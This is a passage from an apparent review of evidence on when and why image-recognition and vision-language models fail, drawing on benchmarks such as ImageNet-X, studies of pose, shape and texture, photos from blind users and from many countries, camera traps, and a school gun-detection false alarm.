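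### Weaknesses shared by 2,200 models

Overlapping errors are more useful to a forecaster if the images have something describable in common. For ImageNet-X, annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs with three typical photographs of the same class. They marked which of 16 factors made it different, such as pose, lighting, texture or an object blocking the view, and described the difference in their own words. A program then used the description to select the most important factor. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues applied these annotations to 2,200 models and calculated, for each factor:

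error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

A ratio of 2 means that the model errs twice as often on those images as it does overall.

Among 209 models compared, those with similar overall accuracy also had similar accuracy on each factor that varied between images, such as pose or texture. Most did badly when the object had an unusual texture or shape, belonged to an unusual subcategory (an uncommon breed, for instance), was behind another object or appeared with other objects. They handled differences in pose, pattern, background and colour relatively well. These strengths and weaknesses were much the same for supervised and self-supervised models, for models trained on more data, and for models trained with techniques meant to make them more robust.

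The annotations describe tendencies in groups of images. One vision transformer, a common type of network, was 84% accurate overall. On images with any of its three worst factors, its error rate was 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall rate, or about a third, so a forecaster who expected it to miss every partly hidden object would usually be wrong. The weak factors also varied with the kind of object. Blocked views caused this model much more trouble with boats and snakes than with clothing and household goods.

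Developers can shift these weaknesses, sometimes by accident. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with stronger random cropping, it got better at recognising objects despite changes of pose and partial views, but worse at recognising unusual subcategories. Randomly altering the colours of the training images made the model more accurate on images with colour differences or darkness, but less accurate on those with changes of pose.

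Some of the shared weaknesses may be errors in the labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the best models did worst on the same factors for which ImageNet's original labels were least accurate. They did not test whether correcting the labels would remove the pattern. The definition of "typical" also came from ResNet-50, so the annotations partly describe how a photograph differs from those that one network classifies easily.

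### How severe the remaining errors are

Peychev and colleagues grouped errors by what the model had confused rather than by what was unusual about the photo. Their program first removes answers that are arguably correct, then checks whether each remaining error has a milder explanation, such as a confusion between two similar classes, an object that has no ImageNet label of its own, or another object that often appears alongside the one the model named. It classifies any error without such an explanation as severe.

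Confusions between similar classes made up as much as 88% of the errors on animals and other organisms, but at most 50% of those on man-made objects. Misleading associations explained up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects. When an accurate model misidentifies a warbler, it is therefore more likely to mistake it for another kind of warbler than for a bucket. Its errors on household objects are harder to characterise.

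For man-made objects, the share of severe errors fell as accuracy rose, and it fell about three times as fast once a model passed roughly 93% accuracy. This accuracy measure counts a prediction as correct if it names any object in the picture. Models trained on more images had a smaller share of severe errors and more confusions between similar classes, even at about the same accuracy. Peychev and colleagues describe this effect as rather modest. They compared existing models that also differed in other ways, so training-set size may not be the cause.

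The program is reasonably reliable, but it somewhat overstates how many errors are unexplained. Experts had explained 378 of one large model's errors. The program classed 62 of these as severe, and it agreed with the experts' category for 73% of the rest.

### A common cause in 2026 models

VLMs also share weaknesses, at least when they have to draw conclusions from what they see. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions whose answers people can infer at a glance from a photograph or video clip. One question asks whether the "T" of a shop sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly.

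The analysis covered 8,573 wrong answers from 24 of the models. Another model, Claude Opus 5, read each question, the reference answer and the wrong answer, and assigned the error one of eleven causes, such as misjudging size or missing the decisive clue. On 503 of the questions, at least five models failed. For the median question in this group, 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason.

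Part of this agreement comes from the type of question. For example, misjudged size caused 62% of all failures on questions about whether something would fit or work. In the other question types, the most common cause accounted for 23% to 56% of failures. If each model's cause of failure were drawn at random from the usual causes for that type of question, the most common cause would cover only about half of the failing models on a typical question. The actual figure was 80%, which suggests that something in the individual questions also leads models to make the same mistake.

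The finding is limited evidence about recognition. If a model answers that the "T" would hit the stop sign, it has almost certainly mistaken an overlap in the picture for a real alignment, because the question leaves little room for any other mistake. Claude Opus 5 assigned all the causes, and Guo and colleagues do not report that people checked its labels. The test also deliberately leaves out questions that a closer look would settle, so it mostly measures inference. Even so, misidentifying an object, person or role accounted for 20% of the failures.

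### Shared errors and foreseen errors

Many models can make the same error without anyone having predicted it. Kaplun and colleagues could identify hard images only after training dozens of networks, and Guo and colleagues looked for common causes after the models had answered. Gal, writing about traffic lights, and Kamath and colleagues base their arguments on how people write captions, not on a record of errors.

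A record of past failures can help forecast which images in an existing test the next model will miss, but it doesn't cover photographs that no model has been tested on. For a new photograph, a forecaster needs a property that people can recognise in advance, such as a partly hidden object, and evidence that earlier models did badly on images with that property. ImageNet-X provides both, but only for 16 factors.

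Shared errors can also be harder to find than errors that only one model makes. A company that runs two networks and checks only the photographs they disagree on will miss every photograph that both mislabel in the same way.

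## Laboratory tests with altered shape, pose and texture

Photographs in a test such as ImageNet differ in many ways. If a model misses a bus that stands at an odd angle, in poor light and behind a lamp post, it is unclear which of these caused the error. In a laboratory test, an experimenter changes one property of a picture, such as the pose or the surface texture, and holds the rest fixed. If accuracy falls, the change is the cause. Experimenters often show the same pictures to people, because a picture that nobody can recognise may contain too little information.

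Many of the altered pictures look unlike anything a user would photograph. A model can fail on them and still do well on ordinary photographs, so it is unclear how far each test's results apply outside the laboratory.

### Seventeen sets of altered pictures

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. Five sets each contain one kind of altered picture: sketches, edges alone, black silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other 12 cover changes such as noise, blur, low contrast, false colours and rotation, often at several strengths. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and then chose among 16 categories such as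 chair, dog and aeroplane. Each model had been trained on between 1 million and about 1 billion images.

On average, models trained on ImageNet alone were less accurate than people. Those trained on much more data came close to human accuracy, and one of them, Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million images, beat people by a wide margin. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 test sets. The size of the training set affected accuracy more than the design of the network did.

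Training a model to resist one kind of change can make it worse at handling another. Five of the networks had been trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. The networks with stronger training of this kind made more errors on randomly damaged pictures, and turning a picture by 90 degrees cut the five networks' accuracy by 50%.

### Error consistency

Error consistency measures how far two observers, who may be people or models, err on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies. If their errors were independent, the expected share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong would be

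c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares this with the share actually observed, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that both observers fail on exactly the same pictures. Without the correction for chance, any two highly accurate observers would look similar. For example, two observers who are each 95% accurate and never err on the same picture still agree on 90% of the pictures, but their κ is about −0.05.

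In an invented example, a person labels 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly and a model labels 900 correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 720 pictures and both wrong on about 20, so c_exp is 0.74. Suppose that both are actually wrong on 60. Then both are right on 760, c_obs is 0.82, and

κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

The model fails on 30% of the pictures that the person missed (60 of 200) and 5% of those that the person got right (40 of 800), so even this moderate κ would help a forecaster a good deal. κ cannot exceed 0.62 here because the person makes more errors than the model, so some of the person's errors must fall on pictures that the model gets right.

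Geirhos and colleagues found that large-scale training narrowed the gap between models and people much more in accuracy than in error consistency. On 12 of the 17 sets, including those with noise, false colours and rotation, models had become more accurate than people, but the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edges, blur, and conflicts between shape and texture), people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy almost determined how closely its errors matched theirs. Some of that relationship may come from the formula for error consistency (κ). A model with 50% accuracy cannot have a κ above 0.4 with a person who scores 80%, and this ceiling rises as the model's accuracy approaches the person's.

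The amount of training data does not by itself explain how closely a model's errors resemble people's. CLIP made the most human-like errors of all the models. Noisy Student had a similar amount of data and higher accuracy, but its errors were much less human-like. To test whether CLIP's labels explained this, the experimenters had CLIP relabel ImageNet's training images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. The resulting model was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50.

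Models made errors far more like one another's than like people's. On sketches, most supervised networks, self-supervised networks and vision transformers made highly consistent errors despite their different designs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar pictures learn the same shortcuts, which are features that happen to identify objects in those pictures but not in others. In support, they report that two copies of one network trained on very different datasets agreed less in their errors than two quite different networks trained on the same dataset. For a developer predicting which altered pictures a new model will miss, the errors of another model with similar training data are therefore likely to be a better guide than what people find difficult.

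These tests do not directly predict failures on ordinary photographs. Users take blurred and low-contrast pictures, but rarely ones in false colours. Miller and colleagues' results with random noise also show that accuracy on altered photographs can vary quite independently of accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Turning objects upside down

Turning an object changes which parts are visible and how they are arranged, whereas blur and noise leave its overall structure in place. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny (2023) made 27,540 pictures from computer models of 17 objects. They turned each object around one of three axes and placed it against a plain grey background or one of two suitable scenes. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so errors on the turned objects were unlikely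 to come from the objects themselves.

All 38 networks tested were less accurate when the object was turned by more than 10 degrees. They lost 29.5 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from 14.5 to 45.5. Networks trained on ImageNet's usual million or so images were mostly among the least accurate, those trained on a larger version of ImageNet did better, and those trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images did best. CLIP was an exception, perhaps because it had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's categories.

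The number of training images alone did not determine how the models ranked. SWAG, a supervised model trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did no better than the largest version of Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million. Unlike SWAG, Noisy Student was trained with rotated and slanted copies of pictures. A smaller version of Noisy Student trained on the same images did only about as well as networks trained on far fewer, so a network also needs enough parameters to benefit from a large collection.

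Errors were most common when the object was turned 90 degrees out of the picture plane. At that angle, even the best network mistook a tank for a shield and a cannon for a harp. Some objects are impossible to identify when turned this way, since a jeep seen from underneath could be almost any car, but most people would not mistake the cannon for a harp.

The experiment also produced a simple forecasting rule. When Abbas and Deny both turned the objects and changed their size, accuracy for most networks was close to the product of the accuracies under each change alone:

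accuracy with both changes ≈ accuracy when turned × accuracy when resized

Under this rule, a network that recognises 80% of turned objects and 90% of resized ones should recognise about 72% of objects that are both turned and resized (invented numbers). If the rule held in general, a developer with twenty conditions to check could measure each one separately instead of testing a million combinations. Small weaknesses would also add up, since ten changes that each leave 95% accuracy would together leave about 60%. But only one combination of changes supports the rule, and the experimenters tested it against a grey background to keep the surroundings from interfering.

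These networks do much better on ordinary photographs. Abbas and Deny tested them on about 10,000 pictures taken from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same categories, which mostly show objects from familiar angles. Four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on both. People who walk around a chair rarely film it from below, so the rendered pictures include many views that the videos do not. Most of the models in ImageNet-X also handled differences in pose relatively well. The pose test identifies a real weakness, but using its 29.5-point average to forecast errors on holiday photographs would greatly overestimate them. The test is a better guide to how well a robot will recognise a fallen chair or an overturned car.

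### People with only a glimpse

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better than models on the same kind of picture. They showed 24 people, five vision networks and six VLMs 147 pictures of 51 objects, without backgrounds. Each observer had to choose between two names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first round, half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a flickering pattern. In the second, they could look for as long as they liked, and took two seconds on average.

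| Observer | Upright objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
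| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People recognised turned objects as easily as upright ones when they had enough time, but did about as badly as the vision networks when they had only 40 milliseconds. This qualifies the earlier result that models had caught up with people, because Geirhos and colleagues gave people only 200 milliseconds. They chose that limit to make the comparison fair to networks that process a picture in a single pass, and acknowledged that people might do better with more time.

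People who saw the images only briefly had similar accuracy to the vision networks but failed on different pictures. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. For example, all five networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, which most people did not, and most people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which no network did. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely on overall structure when they have only a brief glimpse, while networks rely on details, such as the resemblance between the stretcher's legs and matchsticks. This explanation is less certain than the statistical result because it is based on a few examples.

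One network's errors predicted those of others. The experimenters had picked 45 of the 96 turned pictures because Noisy Student got them wrong and the other 51 because it got them right. The five other networks scored 80.0% on the pictures that Noisy Student had recognised and 54.2%, hardly better than guessing, on those it had missed. People did about equally well on both groups. The test made these shared errors easier to find, because the wrong answer on offer was the one that Noisy Student had given. Because of how the pictures were chosen, the accuracies in the table underestimate how well the networks would do on objects turned at random.

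The results for the two Gemini models show that not every model that learns from the web has this weakness. Ollikka and colleagues offer two explanations. A VLM receives both names along with the picture and might check each name against the picture, as a person can, or Gemini's training data may have contained more turned objects. Google has published too little about the training to decide between these explanations. From what was publicly known about the six VLMs before the test, outsiders could not have predicted that Gemini would score 97% and Claude 3 Opus 46%. (Claude's score can fall below 50% because the experimenters also counted answers outside the two options as wrong.) All six date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current versions.

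### Outline against texture

When a picture shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, a model may answer "cat" or "elephant". A model's shape bias is the share of these answers that match the outline, and the remaining share is its texture bias. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) gives figures for five leading networks. When only the outer contour indicated the shape, the networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, which gives a texture bias of 27 / (35 + 27), or 44%. People were right in 87% of trials when they had to name the shape and in 56% when they had to name the texture.

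The tasks differed, because only the people knew which property to name. But the networks matched either the shape or the texture in only about 61% of trials, so they would score lower than people did for shape alone, even if both kinds of answer counted as correct. A weakness of shape bias is that it does not measure how often a network recognises objects. A network that recognised 4% of objects by shape and 1% by texture would be nearly useless, yet its shape bias would be 80%, higher than the 56% of these networks.

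Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, tested shape without any competing texture. They disrupted the overall arrangement of animal silhouettes while preserving the local features of the outline, so an ear or paw was still recognisable but in the wrong place. They concluded that deep networks lack people's sensitivity to how the parts of a shape fit together.

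A study in *iScience*, led by Biyu He with Mugihiko Kato as first author, has since repeated this kind of comparison on a much larger scale. According to a Swiss press report, cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or a frame filled with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when the silhouette was the only clue.

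In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed. cash.ch lists some of the networks' answers for cats and butterflies, including "crossword", "window grille", "chain mail" and "nematode". These match ImageNet's class names, which suggests that many of the networks had to choose from that list. "Crossword" is a reasonable description of a field of crosses. Some of the failures may therefore again occur because a picture shows two things and only one label counts, but this does not explain the failures on plain silhouettes.

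Models trained on both images and text came closer to people's accuracy overall, but they too lost this advantage when an object's overall shape was disturbed or was the only cue. This agrees with the 2021 result, in which silhouettes were among the five sets where people still did better than models.

*KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* ("AI often fails on simple silhouettes", n-tv, 2026) raises the question of self-driving cars. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) explains that people rely on an object's rough outline in fog, at dusk or when something blocks the view, and that a machine would need to do the same. It is plausible that errors on real roads will occur in these conditions. But fog removes texture, whereas the crosses replace it with a misleading one, and a car's cameras also record movement. Checking the prediction would require testing a driving system on foggy scenes.

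The evidence better supports a more modest forecast, that models will struggle with objects of unusual texture or shape. In ImageNet-X, both were among the main sources of error on ordinary photographs too, so someone who knew only the laboratory results could have predicted errors on a knitted teapot or a car covered in leaves. Laboratory tests do, however, make pose look like a larger problem than it usually is.

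### Differences between networks

Averages over 200 networks can hide large differences between them. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, arranged to show a different object in each. A model that names both objects correctly must be using the arrangement of the pieces. Models differed widely in this ability, so a forecast that "networks ignore overall shape" is too broad, and a developer needs to test the particular model.

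Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, studied a related ability, joining separate pieces of a line into one outline. They tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on pictures from 12 everyday categories, including bananas and shovels. The networks were perfect on the full-colour pictures but far behind people on black-and-white versions broken into fragments. The colour scores therefore did not predict the fragment scores, and someone forecasting from the fragment scores alone would have wrongly expected many errors on the colour pictures.

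Doshi (2025) reports that standard networks trained to recognise objects do not link aligned pieces of edge as people do, but can learn to with fine-tuning. Ordinary training probably doesn't teach this because texture and colour are usually enough to identify the object. If so, the weakness will show up in photographs only where these cues are missing, as in a line drawing on a sign or a bicycle behind a picket fence.

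### Pictures that contradict expectations

Many vision-language models answer "2" when shown a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs are visible. They may be unable to count the legs, or they may be relying on having learned that birds have two legs instead of using the picture. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these explanations by adding examples to the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer, such as a dog with five legs and the answer "5". Because the examples don't change the network's parameters, if they correct the error, the model must already have been able to count the legs.

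The experiment covered animals' legs and colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. For each task, an image generator produced some pictures that matched the usual expectation and others that contradicted it, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. The main test had 650 matching pictures and 510 contradicting ones. Two people checked every picture without knowing the intended answer. The table shows the accuracy of five models of similar size on both kinds of picture combined.

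| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |

In the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, examples raised accuracy by 27.2 points on the pictures that contradicted expectations and by only 2.9 on the others. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 points on the first kind and lost 1.6 on the second. Examples can also help by showing a model what form of answer to give, but that would raise accuracy on both kinds of picture. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and the 8-billion version became less accurate on pictures of objects facing unusual directions.

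A second experiment supports the same explanation. Wang, Wu and colleagues identified the parts of the picture that the network had represented as, say, "peacock" rather than "leg", and blocked those parts while the network produced its answer. With no examples in the prompt, this raised Gemma-4's accuracy at counting legs from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less in all five tasks.

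Examples did not reliably help where the ability was weak. The experimenters showed Qwen3-VL pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where nothing about the shapes suggested a particular number. Giving it sixteen examples improved accuracy for some numbers and reduced it for others, including 10 and 15. On the animal pictures, examples also helped less with four or five legs than with fewer. A failed test alone therefore does not show whether a model lacks an ability or fails to use one it has, and these two problems need different remedies.

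These errors are unusually easy to predict. Anyone who knows that peacocks have two legs can predict, without access to the training data, that a model may fail on a three-legged one and that its wrong answer will be "2". Ordinary photographs would hardly reveal the problem, because the expected answer is nearly always correct for them and a model can score well on peacocks without counting any legs.

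Adding examples to the prompt is also less useful in practice than it looks. About half of the examples showed altered pictures, which gave the model a cue to expect more. It would have no such cue if someone uploaded a single photograph of a three-legged dog. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the examples raised leg-counting accuracy by 32.6 percentage points on altered animals but lowered it by 7.0 points on normal ones. If one animal in 1,000 had an unexpected number of legs (an invented figure), adding the examples to every prompt would correct about 0.3 errors per 1,000 photographs and introduce about 70.

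## Errors found in users' photographs and deployed systems

Errors on users' photographs matter to someone, but their causes are harder to find than in a laboratory test. Researchers who collect and label many such photographs can calculate an error rate for that collection. A news report of a single incident shows that an error can happen, but usually not how often or why.

### Photographs taken by blind and low-vision people

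People who are blind or have low vision use phone apps to find out what is in front of the camera. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on pictures from two such apps. One collection, ORBIT, has 3,822 videos of 486 objects, filmed by 67 people. The other, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 photographs from an app that answers questions about pictures. For comparison, the paper also tested the models on two collections of photographs from the web.

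Accuracy averaged 15 percentage points lower on the blind and low-vision users' pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for a large network trained on LAION-2B to 22.8 points for a small network trained on much less data.

The models always chose from the same number of names, but the tasks were not equally hard because the four collections contain different objects. Some of the 15-point difference may come from the lists of names. Massiceti and colleagues also made comparisons within the users' own pictures, which are better evidence about causes. They identified the objects, the quality of the pictures and the wording of the labels as causes.

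### Guide canes and Braille displays

ORBIT includes 55 objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes, Braille displays and liquid level sensors. In each task, a model chose the object's name from a list of 20, and the other 19 names were of everyday objects. The table gives average accuracy for objects filmed alone and among other things. It also includes two attempts to help the models, one using descriptions written by GPT-4 and the other using five example pictures of each object instead of text.

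| What the model received | Alone: assistive | Alone: everyday | Among other things: assistive | Among other things: everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 41.8% | 58.9% | 25.8% | 50.9% |
| Descriptions by GPT-4 | 50.1% | 57.0% | 34.2% | 49.4% |
| Five example pictures | 86.2% | 88.3% | 54.5% | 69.1% |

To see whether the training data could explain the gap, Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B, another open web collection. Per search term, assistive objects appeared 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones. This probably exaggerates their rarity, because the researchers used about 15 names for each kind of assistive object and only two for each everyday one, and little-used names lower the average. Counted per kind of object, the difference is only about twofold, but this understates the rarity of assistive objects because a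 longer list of names finds more captions. The true difference is probably between these two estimates.

The smaller LAION-400M model gained 6 points for each tenfold increase in concept frequency. At that rate, even a 16-fold difference in frequency would account for only about 7 points of the measured gaps, which were 17 and 25 points. Rarity does help explain why the gap stayed about the same in models trained on more data, because the larger collections were nearly as unbalanced as the smaller one.

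Much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from the objects' names. GPT-4's descriptions changed only the text, but they cut the gap from 17 points to 7 for objects filmed alone. With five example pictures and no text, the gap was only 2 points, so the image encoder could already tell most of these objects apart. The "Victor Reader Stream", for example, is a device that plays talking books, but its name gives little idea of what it looks like. When Massiceti and colleagues gave that name to DALL-E 2, an image generator that uses CLIP, it produced images of books and rivers.

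Examples helped less when other objects were in view, leaving a gap of about 15 points that did not close even with 40 examples. Their benefit also depended on large-scale training. With examples, the gap was 9 to 10 times as large for models trained on fewer than 100 million pairs as for those trained on more than a billion.

The usual tests do not include guide canes, although someone who knew what blind people own could have proposed them as a test category before any of these models existed.

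### Blur, darkness and the word "plastic"

Someone who cannot see the screen may take a blurred, dark or tilted picture without knowing it. Annotators had marked such faults in both collections, so Massiceti and colleagues could fit a statistical model to estimate how much each fault lowers the chance of a correct answer, with the other recorded faults held constant.

| Fault | Loss of accuracy, ORBIT | Loss of accuracy, VizWiz |
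|---|---|---|
| Blur | 11 points | 1 point |
| Unusual camera angle | 9 points | 8 points |
| Something blocking the object | 9 points | 14 points |
| Too dark or too bright | 23 points | 8 points |

Each effect had the same direction in both collections, but its size often differed. A developer who used ORBIT to estimate how much blur worsens recognition in VizWiz would have overestimated the effect about tenfold.

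The way people take pictures can mislead an analysis of image faults. Bad framing lowered accuracy in VizWiz, but badly framed objects were easier to recognise in ORBIT. ORBIT's organisers had asked people to start filming close to the object and then move back, so the early frames cut off part of the object but also showed it large. Other faults may also coincide with something that nobody recorded.

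Most image faults reduced recognition of assistive objects no more than recognition of everyday ones. The exception was overexposure. Adding the penalty for an unusual object to the penalty for a blurred picture would therefore give a roughly accurate forecast.

The third cause is that blind people often describe objects by touch, so they may say "plastic cup" where a sighted person would say "yellow mug". The models were 7.1 points more accurate when the label gave an object's colour than when it gave its material. Part of this difference may be because colour is more informative, since a list of 20 objects can easily contain several plastic ones. But that cannot explain why adding the correct material to an object's name made the text embedding match the picture slightly worse than the name alone did. The captions in the three collections mentioned colours about four times as often as materials.

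Systems built on CLIP had similar trouble. OWL-ViT, which draws boxes around named objects, found 6 of 10 everyday objects in all nine pictures of each, but did so for only 3 of 10 assistive objects. The researchers had picked the objects that CLIP handled best and worst, so these figures illustrate the problem without measuring how common it is.

### Household objects around the world

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) found in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* that publicly available recognition systems did worse on household items from low-income countries. After examining the errors, they suggested that this was mainly because objects such as dish soap look different from place to place, and because familiar objects appear in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

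*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) examines whether better models had solved this problem. It tests 98 models, from older networks to CLIP models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, on two collections of photographs that people took in their own homes and neighbourhoods. Dollar Street has 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six world regions.

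For each point gained on ImageNet, models gained an average of 1.44 points on three common variants of ImageNet but only 0.53 points on Dollar Street. ImageNet scores still accounted for 93% of the variation between models in average Dollar Street accuracy. A developer could therefore have forecast the slow progress from earlier models' scores, but only after someone had collected the Dollar Street photographs.

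The accuracy gap between Europe, where accuracy was highest, and Africa, where it was lowest, did not shrink. On Dollar Street it averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. Richards and colleagues also report that the gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. Some increase is to be expected, because a model that recognises almost nothing cannot have a large gap. For example, if accuracy rose from 9% to 35% in Europe and from 4% to 18% in Africa (invented numbers), the gap would grow from 5 points to 17 even though accuracy in Africa had more than quadrupled. But accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe, so African households still benefited less from the improvement.

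On GeoDE, by contrast, the regional gap was 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and progress on ImageNet did not predict whether the gap would grow or shrink. DINOv2, a self-supervised model of moderate size trained on curated images, had the smallest gap, at 2.5 points, but its gap on Dollar Street was still large. Dollar Street was designed to cover a wide range of incomes, so its regional gap may partly reflect differences in household income.

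Some of the gap may also come from the labels. To test so many models, Richards and colleagues had to translate ImageNet's class names into those of Dollar Street. They then retrained only the last layer of one network, which turns its internal representation into a label, on Dollar Street pictures. Accuracy on other Dollar Street pictures rose from 23% to 77%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Such a large gain from retraining one layer suggests that the network's representation of the object was often good enough and the error lay in converting it to a label. On GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining, accuracy rose from 65% to 77% and the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points, so the benefit was not limited to learning Dollar Street's labels.

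Richards and colleagues trusted the labels because the households had supplied them. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) re-annotates Dollar Street, grouping objects by what people use them for, giving culturally specific items their proper names and correcting earlier mislabelling. Such errors and missing names would make models look worse than they are, probably most for households whose belongings have no common English name.

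The problem persists in newer models. *SigLIP 2* reports zero-shot accuracy of 50.5% to 55.2% on Dollar Street and 90.6% to 94.9% on GeoDE, depending on network size and image size. The largest accuracy gap between income groups on Dollar Street was only slightly smaller than for the original SigLIP. Both collections test household objects from around the world, yet their scores differ by about 40 points. A forecast for "household objects in Africa" therefore means little unless it specifies who takes the pictures and what names the model can choose from.

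### Wildlife cameras in new places

Ecologists who record animals with automatic cameras often want to apply a model trained elsewhere. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that published accuracy scores poorly predict how such a model will perform. Their *PLOS Biology* article relies on evidence from earlier studies rather than a new experiment.

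One network was trained on more than 3 million camera images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images from those studies, but as low as 36% accurate on other collections from the same region. In a study of bird flocks, the models with the best standard scores for locating body parts were not the most accurate when people checked the results by hand. Two studies of medical images also found that good results on one measure did not carry over to another.

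O'Shea-Wheller and Murray attribute these failures to the number of ways pictures can vary. An animal can appear at any distance and angle, against any background and beside any other species, and no test set covers all the combinations. They conclude that most current measures of how well a model transfers are severely misleading outside narrow tasks.

This goes further than their examples support. The 36% is the worst result for one network, trained on about a hundredth as many images as CLIP. Miller and colleagues' results for pre-trained models also show that scores at familiar camera locations are usually higher than scores at new ones, but still help identify the better model.

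The 61-point drop is near the bad end of the range for camera-trap recognition. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* reviews 201 studies of the subject published between 2020 and 2026. Models typically scored 80% to 99% on their own test data and lost between 6 and nearly 70 points elsewhere. Only 62% of the studies tested a model beyond its training data, and that share has not risen since 2020.

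O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test images, state the conditions under which a score should hold, and provide online tools that let others try a model on their own labelled pictures. They write that, until better tests exist, the only true evaluation is one on data from the intended use. They do not test this advice by comparing projects that checked a model locally with projects that did not, but it follows from how sampling works. The 3/n bound, for instance, holds only if the test pictures come from the same source as the pictures the model will be used on.

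According to *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, adapting a broadly pre-trained model with a few hundred local images restores most of the lost performance. An ecologist would need to test the adapted model on separate images, because its score on the images used to adapt it would be too high. The kind of error also matters. Estimates of where a species lives can be reliable despite a moderate number of wrong labels, but many false sightings can badly distort them.

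### A crisp packet and a gun alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, an Omnilert system that searches school camera footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police officers pointed guns at him, then handcuffed and searched him. They found only an empty crisp packet, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon*.

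The recognition error and a missed cancellation together brought the police. A timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) shows that the system issued the alert at 7.04 pm and that safety staff had cancelled it by 7.06. At 7.17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. The first patrol arrived at 7.23.

This one case shows that the system can mistake a student with a crisp packet for an armed student. The school district had expected such errors, since it had warned people not to bring objects that look like weapons, but nobody seems to have anticipated that a crisp packet would cause one.

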